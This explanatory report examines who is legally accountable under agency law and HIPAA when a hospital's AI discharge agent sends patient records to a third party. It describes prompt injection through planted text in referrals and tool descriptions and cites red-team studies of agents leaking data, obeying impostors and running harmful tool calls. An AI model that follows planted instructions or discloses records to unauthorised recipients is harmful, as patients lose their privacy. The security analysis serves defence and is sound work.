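# Who is accountable when a hospital's AI agent discloses patient data to a third party

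## Who is involved when a hospital's AI agent discloses patient data?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans a series of steps, such as reading a patient's record, booking an appointment or sending a message, and uses tools to carry them out. Hospitals have begun to use agents for administrative and some clinical work. An agent with access to records and a messaging system can disclose a patient's data before anyone at the hospital has looked at the message, whereas a chatbot only produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

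Usually, one company trains the model behind a hospital's AI agent, another turns it into a product for hospitals, others run the services the agent calls, and the hospital deploys it. When patient data reaches someone who should not have it, one organisation may have made the mistake, another may have to answer to the regulator, and a third may have to pay.

### The discharge example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an agent that arranges care for patients going home. For each patient, the agent reads the record, works out what the patient needs (a visiting nurse, a wheelchair, physiotherapy), picks a provider and sends that provider a referral with parts of the record attached. While doing this, the agent discloses the records of 1,200 patients to an outside company that has no right to them. The records contain names, addresses, diagnoses and medication lists.

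These are the parties:

| Party | Part in the example |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model underneath the agent and sells access to it. It may know nothing about how this hospital has set the agent up. |
| Fine-tuner | Adapts the model into a discharge product, by further training or by instructions and software around it. Its software includes the step that matches a patient with a provider. |
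| Tool provider | Runs a service the agent calls, here the messaging service that delivers referrals. Other tool providers may handle scheduling, storage or the connection to the records. |
| Deploying hospital | Puts the agent to work on its patients' data, and decides which records it can open and whom it can write to. |
| Clinician | The doctor or nurse whose login the agent uses, so that the hospital's systems log the agent's actions under that person's name. |
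| Patients | The 1,200 people whose data went out. Most of them have no contract with any of the companies and may not know that an agent handled their discharge. |
| Recipient | The outside company, a "third party" in the sense that it is neither the hospital nor one of its authorised contractors. |

One organization can fill more than one of these roles. A model developer may sell a product directly to hospitals, and a large hospital may do its own fine-tuning. Privacy laws also use their own categories, which don't match the roles in the table exactly. HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, distinguishes covered entities from business associates, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, distinguishes controllers from processors.

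The disclosure could have come about in at least four ways:

1. The hospital gave the agent too much access and set no limit on recipients. The agent could open any patient's record and write to any address, and it wrote to a company whose name it found in an old note.
2. The fine-tuner's product matched the wrong recipient, for instance by confusing two home-care companies with similar names.
3. The tool provider had misconfigured its messaging service. The agent addressed the referrals correctly, and the service delivered them to a different customer.
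4. The model obeyed text that someone had planted in an incoming referral. The text told it to copy discharge records to the outside company. This is prompt injection: text placed in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction.

The result for patients is the same in all four cases, but the legal questions differ because each cause starts with a different party's work. The recipient's position also changes. Under causes 1 to 3, the outside company is probably a bystander that can delete the files and confirm the deletion in writing. Under cause 4, it may well have planned the disclosure.

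Real disclosures are unlikely to fit these categories so neatly. If the hospital had restricted the agent to a list of approved providers, for example, that setting would have blocked the planted instruction in cause 4 and might have caught the bad match in cause 2, but it would not have prevented cause 3, where the agent had the right address. So the hospital's choices can come into question even when someone else made the first error, and a fine-tuner or model developer facing a claim has an obvious reason to raise those choices in its defense.

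### How far hospitals use agents

Parts of the example already exist commercially. UPMC, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, uses agents to contact enrolled patients within 48 hours of discharge, run a first check on their symptoms and pass worrying cases to human care coordinators. Pennic (2026), in *UPMC Expands AI-Native Transitional Care Management Model to 18 Hospitals*, reported that the programme was live in ten hospitals in late August, with eight more due to join in September. Causes 2 and 4 need an agent that reads incoming referrals and chooses providers, and Assort Health launched one that month. It processes specialty referrals, matches patients with providers and schedules the visits, according to Pennic (2026) in *Assort Health Launches AI Agent to Automate End-to-End Referral Conversion*. The commentator Brinsa (2026) also lists prior authorisations (requests for an insurer's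 approval) and support for discharge planning as agent tasks in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, a title that also describes the clinician's place in the example.

Estimates of how many health care organisations use AI agents vary by survey. In the most recent survey, 28% of 250 US health care leaders said their organisations had agents in production, and another 44% said they were piloting or testing them, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in October in *Health care's emerging risk*. The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey for Imprivata, a security company that sells hospitals tools to control who and what can log in to their systems. Imprivata released the results in September. According to Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, a further 21% planned to deploy agents within a year, which leaves about 7% with no such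 plans.

Earlier counts were far lower. In 2025 the health technology research firm KLAS heard from more than 3,000 respondents. Only 17 mentioned agents, and one organisation said it was using them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. Research by Microsoft and The Health Management Academy, a membership body for health system executives, appeared in January 2026. In Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, 3% of respondents had agents in live workflows, 43% were piloting or testing them, and a third had no plans to explore them in the next year or two.

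Some of the gap between 3% and 28% is probably real growth, since hospitals had most of a year to turn pilots into live systems. Some of it probably comes from who answered, because Vanson Bourne surveyed people responsible for identity security and AI strategy, and organisations that employ such people are more likely than most to be running agents. The figures also depend on what respondents count as an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does any one of four things: works in repeated steps where one result shapes the next, calls outside tools, keeps a memory across steps, or coordinates several modules with separate jobs. A good deal of hospital software that an executive might not think to mention meets that definition.

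Imprivata also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a hospital worried about uncontrolled agents is a likely customer. Its respondents reported agents in 33% of clinical workflows, which is hard to reconcile with the 28% of organisations that have any agent in production, unless they were counting pilots or only adopters answered that question. Microsoft sells AI tools to hospitals and had no obvious reason to report a number as low as 3%. Together, the figures suggest that a minority of US health systems now run agents on live work, that many more are trying them out, and that the share is rising quickly. Xu and colleagues, whose literature search ended in October 2025, also found clinical adoption more limited than in many other fields, and they list legal accountability among the concerns raised by agents' autonomy.

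The survey's findings on control bear more directly on the discharge example. 72% of respondents said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department at least occasionally. Although 86% felt confident that they could control what their agents do, only 17% thought their existing systems for managing identities and access would be enough without changes. A hospital that has not adapted its access controls to agents is exposed to cause 1, and it may not find out until after records have been disclosed. Bettelheim also reports experts' warning that an outsider could take over a bot working under a physician's supervision by injecting prompts into it, which is cause 4.

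### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" encourages people to blame the AI agent itself for a disclosure. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the word's meanings in computer science and law. In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it in pursuit of a goal. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. Under the definition quoted from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, the principal agrees that the agent may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and may change the principal's legal position towards others by doing so. A discharge nurse who orders a hospital bed for a patient is the hospital's agent in this sense. If she sends the patient's file to the wrong company, the hospital will usually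 be accountable for her mistake, and she may be too.

Software cannot be an agent in law, as a nurse can, because it is not a person. Under the *Restatement*, Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a person is a human being, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. The *Restatement*'s commentary explicitly excludes computer programs and classes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". English law also excludes software, according to *AI and agency law*, a note by the law firm TSP. Only humans and bodies with legal personality, such as companies, can be agents, since an AI system cannot form an intention, give consent or be held to account.

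Powell would like agency law to recognise newer AI systems as persons. The *Restatement* treats programs as instruments only "at present", and Powell thinks its drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed rules, whereas newer systems react to events that nobody anticipated. If the law does not recognise these systems directly, Powell would let them qualify through a limited liability company that the software controls and that has no human members.

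The 1,200 patients would probably gain little from making the agent a legal person. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that an AI agent cannot pay a fine or damages and cannot appear in court. Legal personhood might allow it to appear in court, but would not give it any money. Unless a legislature also required someone to fund or insure the agent, the patients would have one more defendant but no more compensation, and the companies behind the agent could blame it for the disclosure.

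Agency law may still shape the outcome by analogy. The FKKS lawyers expect courts to apply existing frameworks, including agency, product liability, contract and statute. Desai and Riedl are warier of applying agency rules directly. They call AI agents "fundamentally software" and would treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against, such as an agent exceeding its authority. On either view, responsibility falls on a person or an organisation. In a case Desai and Riedl mention, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer.

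In the discharge example, the clinician and the fine-tuning company could each be the hospital's agent in the legal sense, because the law treats both as persons. The software that sent the records is not a legal agent, but the hospital could still be held responsible for what the clinician or the company did as its agent.

### Four meanings of "accountable"

To call one of these parties accountable can mean four different things.

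Accountability can mean that a party owes a duty to a regulator. The party must protect the data, report the disclosure and answer the regulator's questions. It may have to report and answer questions even if someone else was at fault. If the tool provider misrouted the referrals, the hospital would still normally have to make sure the patients were told.

Accountability can mean paying a penalty. A party that owes a duty pays one only if the regulator concludes that it broke a rule and decides to fine it. Many investigations end instead with a warning or a promise to do better.

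Accountability can mean compensating the patients. Fines generally go to the state, so a patient who wants money needs a legal ground for a claim against a particular defendant and often has to prove harm. A regulator can fine a hospital whose patients receive nothing, and patients can win a settlement over an incident that no regulator pursued.

Finally, being accountable can mean bearing the cost that is left after the parties have passed on what they can. A hospital that has paid may hold an indemnity, which is another party's contractual promise to cover the hospital's losses. It may have recourse, a right to recover some or all of the money from another party responsible for the harm. It may also have insurance.

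A hospital can bear most of the cost of an error in another company's product, as an invented example shows. Suppose the fine-tuner's product matched the wrong recipient, as in cause 2. The regulator fines the hospital $300,000, the hospital settles with the patients for $1,000 each, or $1.2 million in total, and it spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters. These costs add up to $1.9 million. The fine-tuner has agreed to indemnify the hospital, but the contract caps the indemnity at $500,000, so the hospital bears the other $1.4 million, less whatever its insurer pays. In this example, the fine-tuner owes nothing to the regulator or the patients, and it owes the hospital money only because of the indemnity clause.

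Vendors use the word "accountable" more loosely. Pennic's article on UPMC describes a model in which one "accountable operating partner" takes on the technology, outreach, clinical visits, billing and regulatory compliance, which a hospital might otherwise divide among several software vendors. This arrangement gives UPMC one company to call when a referral goes astray, and may make the cause easier to find. Whether the partner would also pay a fine, compensate patients or reimburse UPMC depends on its contract and the statutes that apply to it.

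## How does an agent come to send patient data to the wrong recipient?

A language model only takes in and produces text, so an agent relies on ordinary software around the model to open records and send messages. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model's output specifies, and adds the result to the text the model works from. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the cycle into five stages: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting on the result and learning from it. They warn that a small early error can grow into a harmful action several steps later.

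Suppose one of the 1,200 patients in the discharge example is a woman going home after a hip replacement who needs a visiting nurse. The agent calls the records tool, which adds her record to the model's context window, the text the model works from. That text also includes the hospital's instructions and anything else the agent has read for the task. The agent may save notes about her in a memory that outlasts the task. It then picks a home-care company and calls the messaging tool with an address, a message and an attachment. Her data leave the hospital at that last call, but the mistake that sends them to the wrong recipient may have happened much earlier.

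### From the record to the message

The agent may retrieve more than the referral needs. A visiting nurse needs to know about the hip and the medication, but probably not about a psychiatric admission ten years ago. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on ten different models on 1,182 tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare. There was no attacker, and the agent could finish every task with a narrow set of data. All ten retrieved sensitive information outside that set, in 7% of tasks for the smallest Llama model and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally retrieved more of this information, although GPT-5.1 completed 86% of its tasks and retrieved it in only 21%. Privacy instructions in the prompt removed only a small part of the excess.

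If an agent retrieves more patient data than it needs, a later mistake exposes a whole record when it might have exposed only a name and a phone number. The retrieval itself does not disclose anything to an outsider.

An agent's memory can carry one patient's data into another patient's referral. This might happen if the software files a note under the wrong identifier, or if it searches the memory for similar cases instead of one patient's notes. Products that split the work among several agents create further copies. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that passed a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. Across 4,979 test runs in healthcare and three other fields, data that the task did not require appeared in 27% of final outputs, 47% of shared memories and 69% of messages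 between agents. The paper counts unnecessary sharing inside the system as a leak, so outsiders would have received the data in only some of these cases. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. The finding that a check on outgoing messages misses most of the copying probably still matters to a hospital.

An agent can choose the wrong recipient because of a mix-up like the one in cause 2 or an outdated directory entry. It can also choose wrongly because of how someone describes the recipient. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model refused a request for a patient's details, then disclosed all nine protected fields when a sentence in its instructions was changed to say that the recipient was an automated AI agent. The privacy policy, the data and the request stayed the same. One example cannot show how common this is, but a discharge agent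 may well have to write to another company's intake agent. An agent can also misjudge who has authority over it. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, summarised in Maiti's *Caging the Agents* (2026), one agent gave 124 email records to a person with no such authority, and another accepted a stranger as its owner after the stranger copied the owner's display name.

Even when an agent addresses a message correctly, the messaging service receives everything in the tool call and may store a copy, log the contents or, as in cause 3, deliver them to a different customer.

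An agent can also disclose patient data without opening the record, because language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training data. If a fine-tuner trained the model on real clinical notes, a fragment about one patient could turn up in a message about another, possibly at a different hospital. Tests that supply the records during the task, like those of Zhang and colleagues, do not measure this risk.

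### Why prompt injection works

A referral sent to a hospital might contain a planted line telling the reader to copy every file to an unknown company. A discharge nurse would notice that the line came from someone with no right to give her orders. A language model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. The model has no separate channel for orders, so the hospital's instructions, the patient's record and the referral all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Maiti therefore treats prompt injection as built into these systems rather than as a bug that can be fixed. Developers can train a model to ignore planted orders more often, and the surrounding software can label outside material as untrusted, but the label is only more text, and the model may fail to act on it.

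An attacker can make the agent disclose patient data without access to the hospital's systems, by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a referral, an email or a web page. Qi and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. They cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a crafted email to expose data without the user clicking on anything.

Attackers can also plant text in the written descriptions that tell the model what each tool does, which agents tend to trust. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulated more than 50 working environments, from email to hospital systems, and attacked agents inside them. Against an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 27% for attacks hidden in the material the agent was reading. In one medical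 test, a false hospital policy in a tool's description led an agent to order a colonoscopy and an MRI scan for a patient with simple haemorrhoids.

Chen and colleagues also often saw agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software carry out a harmful tool call and then refuse the request. They suspect this happens because the software tends to issue several calls at once, which leaves little room to weigh each one. A refusal after patient data has been sent does not help the patient.

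Screening incoming text helps only partly. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) reports that existing defences miss planted text that resembles ordinary clinical writing. The paper's own defence checks every clinical judgement against the patient's findings, and it cut the success rate of attacks on a set of medical exam questions to between 4% and 7%. But those attacks were meant to cause wrong medical decisions. A planted line about where to send copies of a record contains no clinical judgement to check, so this defence would probably not catch it.

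### Who controls each step

Control is usually shared, and it varies between products. For the discharge example, a typical division would look like this:

| Step | Main control | Others who can cause or prevent the error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the record | The hospital grants access | The fine-tuner decides what the product asks for; the provider of the records connector decides whether it can ask for single fields |
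| Producing the next action from the working text | The model developer trains the model; the fine-tuner writes the instructions and selects the text | The hospital adds its own instructions and documents |
| Saving notes to memory | The fine-tuner designs the memory | The hospital may set how long notes last; a storage provider may hold them |
| Choosing the recipient | The fine-tuner builds the matching step | The hospital maintains the directory and can restrict who may receive messages |
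| Delivering the message | The tool provider runs the service | The hospital or fine-tuner chooses and configures it |
| Training on patient data | Whoever trains the model | The hospital, if it supplied the records |

The clinician whose login the agent uses has almost no control over whether it sends data to the wrong recipient, unless the product shows a draft and waits for approval. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider writes the instructions, and each company controls only part of the defence. The model developer influences how readily the model follows them, the fine-tuner decides how the product handles outside material, and the hospital decides how much the agent can reach if the attack succeeds.

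The company that chooses an agent's framework, the software that runs its cycle and tools, influences how often attacks succeed, even if it never touches the model. Chen and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.2, in two frameworks. Across all fields, planted text succeeded in 46.7% of tests with OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. When the user was the attacker, the rates were 58.8% and 38.6%. These results make it harder for a fine-tuner to argue that a disclosure was simply the model's fault.

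How often planted text succeeds also depends on the model. On the medical tasks, it succeeded in 37.5% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 62.1% with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, both in OpenAI's framework. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and software, and often no single company has chosen the whole combination.

### How often models fail privacy tests

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 privacy-trap scenarios to test 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models adapted for medicine. Each scenario contains a request that sounds like routine work but would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model fulfilled it. Sixteen involve unauthorised disclosure, 13 involve sharing more than necessary and eight involve misdirected email. The rest cover other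 common lapses, such as posting patient information on social media.

The models breached privacy in 86% of scenarios on average. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all relevant privacy rules, including HIPAA and the GDPR, the average fell to 67%. They then disguised the requests for the ten models that had done better with this instruction, and the average rose to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 73%. The most effective disguise was a superficial reminder to keep the information confidential, which seems to have made improper requests look compliant.

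Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers and agreed with physicians on 186 of 200 sampled answers (93%). Judging errors cannot explain the result, because even if all 14 errors were false alarms and the judge erred as often on the full set, the rate without a warning would still be about 79%. The study's design limits the result more. The models only drafted text and had no tools, the person asking had requested the breach, and the newest model dated from June 2025. The test measures how readily a model helps staff break privacy rules, which is a different problem from an agent choosing the wrong home-care company.

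The agents that Chen and colleagues tested did have tools, and the researchers automatically checked the simulated system to see whether each attack had worked. In the medical tests, the privacy attacks were meant to make the agent collect or expose identifying information that wasn't needed for the task. The table shows the share that succeeded, first with planted text and an innocent user, then with a malicious user. The last column covers all the medical attacks with planted text, most of which were meant to cause wrong treatment or inflated bills.

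| Model and framework | Privacy, planted text | Privacy, malicious user | All medical attacks, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 0% | 13.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 10.0% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0% | 20.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 10.0% | 0% | 22.9% |
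| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 56.7% | 93.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 16.7% | 23.3% | 49.1% |

Most of these agents resisted privacy attacks better than other medical attacks, and none complied when a user openly asked for the improper data. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training puts particular weight on privacy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a large exception. For GPT-5.2, OpenClaw was the safer framework across all fields, but it did slightly worse than OpenAI's framework on the medical privacy attacks with planted text.

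The 0% scores may understate the risk. In 17 of the same project's legal tests, planted text tried to redirect confidential letters to an unauthorised recipient, which closely resembles cause 4. The GPT-5.4 agent that scored 0% on medical privacy sent the letters in 71% of those tests, so its medical score may reflect the kind of attack more than any general reluctance to write to strangers. However, the researchers built their tests from attacks that had already succeeded against a stand-in agent, so the rates describe strong attacks rather than average ones.

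The newest results come from Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmLeak*, published in November. Their agents worked in simulated group chats, some of them about failed hospital referrals. Each agent could look up one confidential record and had explicit orders not to post five fields from it, such as the name and date of birth. An attacker posing as a colleague then tried to talk the agent into posting them. With a single attacker, the share of runs in which the agent disclosed at least one field was:

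- 99.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning
- 98.8% for Qwen3-8B
- 58.9% for GPT-OSS-120B
- 0.6% for GLM 5.2
- 0% for Muse Glimmer 30B

These figures pool healthcare with law, finance and software engineering. All the agents had the same written policy, so the policy alone protected very little, and the choice of model made most of the difference. GLM 5.2 retrieved protected data in 64% of runs but disclosed it in only one run out of 168, so an agent can read sensitive data and still withhold it. At that rate, an attacker who could keep starting new conversations, each with the same chance of success, would have an even chance of a disclosure after about 116 attempts. Muse Glimmer disclosed no protected data in 336 runs, which included attacks by groups, but its true rate could still be about 1%.

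All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The newest commercial model that Chen and colleagues tested is GPT-5.5. Planted text succeeded in 19% of its medical tasks, but they give no separate figure for privacy. None of these studies covers the commercial models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how an agent built on one of those models would perform.

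### What one company found in its own agents

Maiti describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents started out on machines with no firewall and no limit on where they could send data. On 11 March 2026 an automated audit found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 access keys for other services in a settings file. On two machines, any program could read the configuration files that held all of the agent's stored credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day, but some less serious ones on two of the machines remained open.

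An intruder with those keys could have used the agent's access directly, without deceiving the model. That would be an ordinary security failure of a kind hospitals already know, and responsibility would lie with whoever runs the machines. Maiti reports no actual disclosure of patient data, which is mildly reassuring at best, because the dated steps cover only about five weeks (Maiti refers to 90 days) and the company had few ways to see outgoing traffic at the start. The strongest protections, including a fixed list of permitted destinations for each agent, were still part of a planned migration, so the account does not show how well they work.

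### From test rates to real disclosures

A test rate measures how often a particular kind of attack succeeds when someone tries it on the agent. To estimate real disclosures, a hospital would also need to know how often such attacks reach its agent, how often its other safeguards stop them, and how often ordinary mistakes occur.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads 20,000 incoming referrals a year and sends one onward for each. If one referral in 10,000 contained planted orders and the agent obeyed half of them, the hospital could expect one such disclosure a year. If the agent also chose the wrong company as the recipient once in every 1,000 referrals, the hospital could expect 20 more. Planted orders would then cause fewer than one in 20 of these disclosures. That one disclosure might expose far more people, though, because an attacker can use planted text to request records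 in bulk, while a wrong match usually sends one patient's file.

None of the studies measured how often an agent picks the wrong company from a directory when no attacker is involved, which is the number a hospital would most want for causes 1 and 2. The tests are more useful as evidence of what the parties could have known. By late 2026, a vendor or hospital that relied only on a written privacy instruction would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the instruction failing.

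## Who answers under HIPAA?

HIPAA is a 1996 statute, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under it. HHS first issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). That rule limits who may use and receive patient data. The Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic data, and the Breach Notification Rule requires organisations to report certain breaches. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates and imposes penalties, and state attorneys general can also sue. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself and must rely on other law.

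HIPAA applies to an organisation based on what it does with identifiable health information, known as protected health information (PHI). A company that never handles PHI is usually outside the rules, even if its work caused the disclosure.

### Which parties HIPAA covers

The hospital in the discharge example is a covered entity because it is a health care provider that transmits health information electronically. A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on the hospital's behalf is a business associate. HHS can penalise business associates directly (Holland & Hart, *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, 2026), so both the company and the hospital can be held accountable under HIPAA.

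The fine-tuner is a business associate if it runs the product on its own servers or its staff can see the records. A model developer that hosts the model is also a business associate, because the agent sends the patient's details to the developer's servers in the model's input each time it works on a referral. The developer has received PHI even if it deletes the input seconds later. If the developer's contract is with the fine-tuner and not the hospital, it is a subcontractor, and HIPAA treats subcontractors that handle PHI as business associates too.

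A developer whose model runs wholly on the hospital's machines is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate. Under HHS guidance, selling software does not make a company a business associate if the company has no access to PHI. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model therefore cannot expect HHS to pursue the developer when the model follows instructions planted in its input. This changes if the developer logs in remotely to fix problems or receives error reports containing patient details.

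HIPAA exempts "conduits" such as the postal service and internet providers, though HHS reads the exemption narrowly. Tool providers sometimes argue that they only carry messages, but a messaging service that stores referrals is a business associate even if no employee ever opens one.

The clinician whose login the agent uses is normally part of the hospital's workforce, so the hospital answers for what the clinician does at work. Schoolcraft, Meltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability*, consider an emergency physician who enters patient details into a public chatbot. They think a civil penalty against the physician is unlikely, though the employer must impose some sanction, from retraining to dismissal. A clinician whose login an agent used has done much less than this physician, who entered the data personally.

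The outside company that received the files may itself be a covered entity, if it provides home care, or it may be outside HIPAA. If it planted the text in cause 4, it could face prosecution, because knowingly obtaining identifiable health information without authorisation is a federal crime.

### The chain of agreements

Before a business associate handles PHI, the hospital must have a business associate agreement (BAA) with it. The BAA limits what the company may do with the data and requires the company to protect it. The hospital signs a BAA with the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner signs its own with its subcontractors, such as the model's host and the messaging service. The hospital needs a BAA with a subcontractor only if it deals with that company directly.

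Jordan Cohen, a lawyer at Akerman, explains in TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools* that PHI stays PHI as it moves from one company to the next, and that each subcontractor must accept the same restrictions on its use. Cohen thinks the number of companies involved makes AI systems harder to manage than ordinary software, because someone has to track them all and check that every agreement is in place.

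The hospital does not need a BAA with the home-care company that the agent should have written to. The company receives the referral to treat the patient, and HIPAA lets one provider send PHI to another for treatment. The hospital does need a BAA with the messaging service that carries the referral, because the service works on the hospital's behalf.

An agent can cause a HIPAA violation even when it sends a referral to the right nurse. Suppose it finds the usual messaging service offline and switches to a document-sharing tool that someone on the ward connected months ago. If nobody has a business associate agreement with the tool's provider, the disclosure happens when the agent uploads the file. Holland & Hart note that such a disclosure is generally impermissible whatever the hospital's intent. The provider may become a business associate without knowing it, just by storing the file.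 Under HHS's guidance on cloud services, a provider that had no reason to know it held protected health information has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of finding out.

Holland & Hart points out that one vendor can sell the same model in several versions, only some of which come with a business associate agreement (BAA). A hospital's contract with the vendor may therefore not cover the version in use. A clinician may not notice the difference, and an agent choosing among connected tools may not check unless its software requires it to.

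Many hospitals may not have the required BAAs. Schoolcraft and colleagues cite figures showing that 66% of US physicians use AI tools, while only about 23% of health systems report having BAAs for outside AI products. The gap between these figures does not measure how often violations occur, because one is a share of physicians and the other a share of health systems, and some of those physicians may never enter patient data. But 23% is low for an agreement that HIPAA requires whenever an outside AI company handles PHI for a hospital.

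### Limits on what the agent may open

Under the minimum necessary rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires. The rule does not apply when the hospital discloses PHI to another provider for treatment. If the agent sends a visiting nurse the whole record, including a psychiatric admission from ten years ago, the disclosure probably does not break the rule.

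The exception covers disclosures to the nurse but not the agent's own access inside the hospital. For internal use, the hospital must decide which people or roles need which kinds of record, and restrict access to match. But according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a hospital may use or disclose an entire record without justifying each case if its written policies establish that the entire record is reasonably necessary. A hospital could adopt such a policy for patients being discharged, but it would have trouble justifying one that covered cause 1, where the agent could open the record of any patient in the building.

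The Security Rule applies more directly to agents. Its administrative section, 45 CFR 164.308, requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to electronic PHI, measures to reduce those risks, procedures for granting access, regular review of system activity, and a new evaluation when operations change. Connecting an agent to the records system is such a change. The technical section, 45 CFR 164.312, requires access controls, a record of activity in the system, and identity checks on anyone seeking access.

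HHS wrote these rules long before language models, but the access control requirement already applies to AI agents. A hospital must allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights. An agent is a software program, so the hospital has to decide what it may open. The hospital must also assign each user a unique name or number for tracking. Running the agent under a clinician's login weakens that tracking, because nobody can tell from the hospital's logs whether the clinician or the agent took an action.

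An organisation need only guard against threats it can reasonably anticipate, using measures that are reasonable and appropriate given its size, its systems and the cost. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation may document why a measure is unsuitable and adopt an equivalent where that is reasonable. Given the published tests, hospitals and fine-tuners can now reasonably anticipate prompt injection. Fine-tuners owe the same security duties as hospitals when they are business associates.

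### When a disclosure becomes a reportable breach

A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. HIPAA presumes that any impermissible disclosure is a breach. To avoid having to notify patients, the hospital must show a low probability that someone has compromised the data, using a risk assessment with at least four factors:

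- the nature and extent of the PHI, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- who received or used it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk since

In the discharge example, the kind of data counts against the hospital under all four causes, because the files contain names and addresses alongside diagnoses and medication lists. The other factors depend on the recipient. Under cause 2, the fine-tuner's product confuses two home-care companies, and the company that wrongly receives the files routinely handles PHI and has its own HIPAA duties. If its system shows that nobody opened the files, and it confirms in writing that it has deleted them, the hospital has a fair case for a low probability of compromise. Under cause 4, the recipient went looking for the records and has presumably read them, so the hospital could not rely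 on its promise to delete them.

If the hospital cannot show a low probability that the data was compromised, it must notify each patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Because the breach affects at least 500 people, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If more than 500 of the 1,200 patients live in one state, it must also notify prominent media outlets there.

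The hospital is responsible for these notices even when another company caused the breach. Under HIPAA, that company must notify the organisation that hired it, also within 60 days. A contract can require the fine-tuner to write and post the letters, but the hospital must still make sure patients get them.

The notification limits can add up to almost six months. Suppose the messaging service, working as the fine-tuner's subcontractor, discovers on 1 March that it has delivered 1,200 referrals to the wrong customer. It has until 30 April to tell the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner then has until 29 June to tell the hospital, and the hospital has until 28 August to tell the patients. The duty to avoid unreasonable delay should make the real period much shorter, and many BAAs require a vendor to report within days.

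### When the hospital answers for a contractor

Those dates assume each company is an independent contractor. If a business associate is legally the hospital's agent, HIPAA treats the hospital as knowing about a breach as soon as the business associate does. If the fine-tuner were the hospital's legal agent, and the messaging service were the fine-tuner's, the hospital's 60 days could start on 1 March and end on 30 April, possibly before anyone had told the hospital.

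Who can face a penalty also depends on legal agency. Under 45 CFR 160.402(c), a covered entity is liable for violations by its agents, including business associates, when they act within the scope of the agency. A business associate is liable in the same way for its own agents, including subcontractors. The agents in this rule are people and companies, and software is excluded for the same reasons it is not a legal agent generally.

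HHS explained how to apply the test in its commentary on a 2013 revision of the rules. Whether a business associate is the hospital's agent depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how it does the work, particularly by giving instructions along the way. If the hospital can only renegotiate the contract or sue for breach, the business associate is probably not its agent. The contract's label for the relationship does not decide whether the business associate is an agent, and the right to give instructions counts even if the hospital never uses it.

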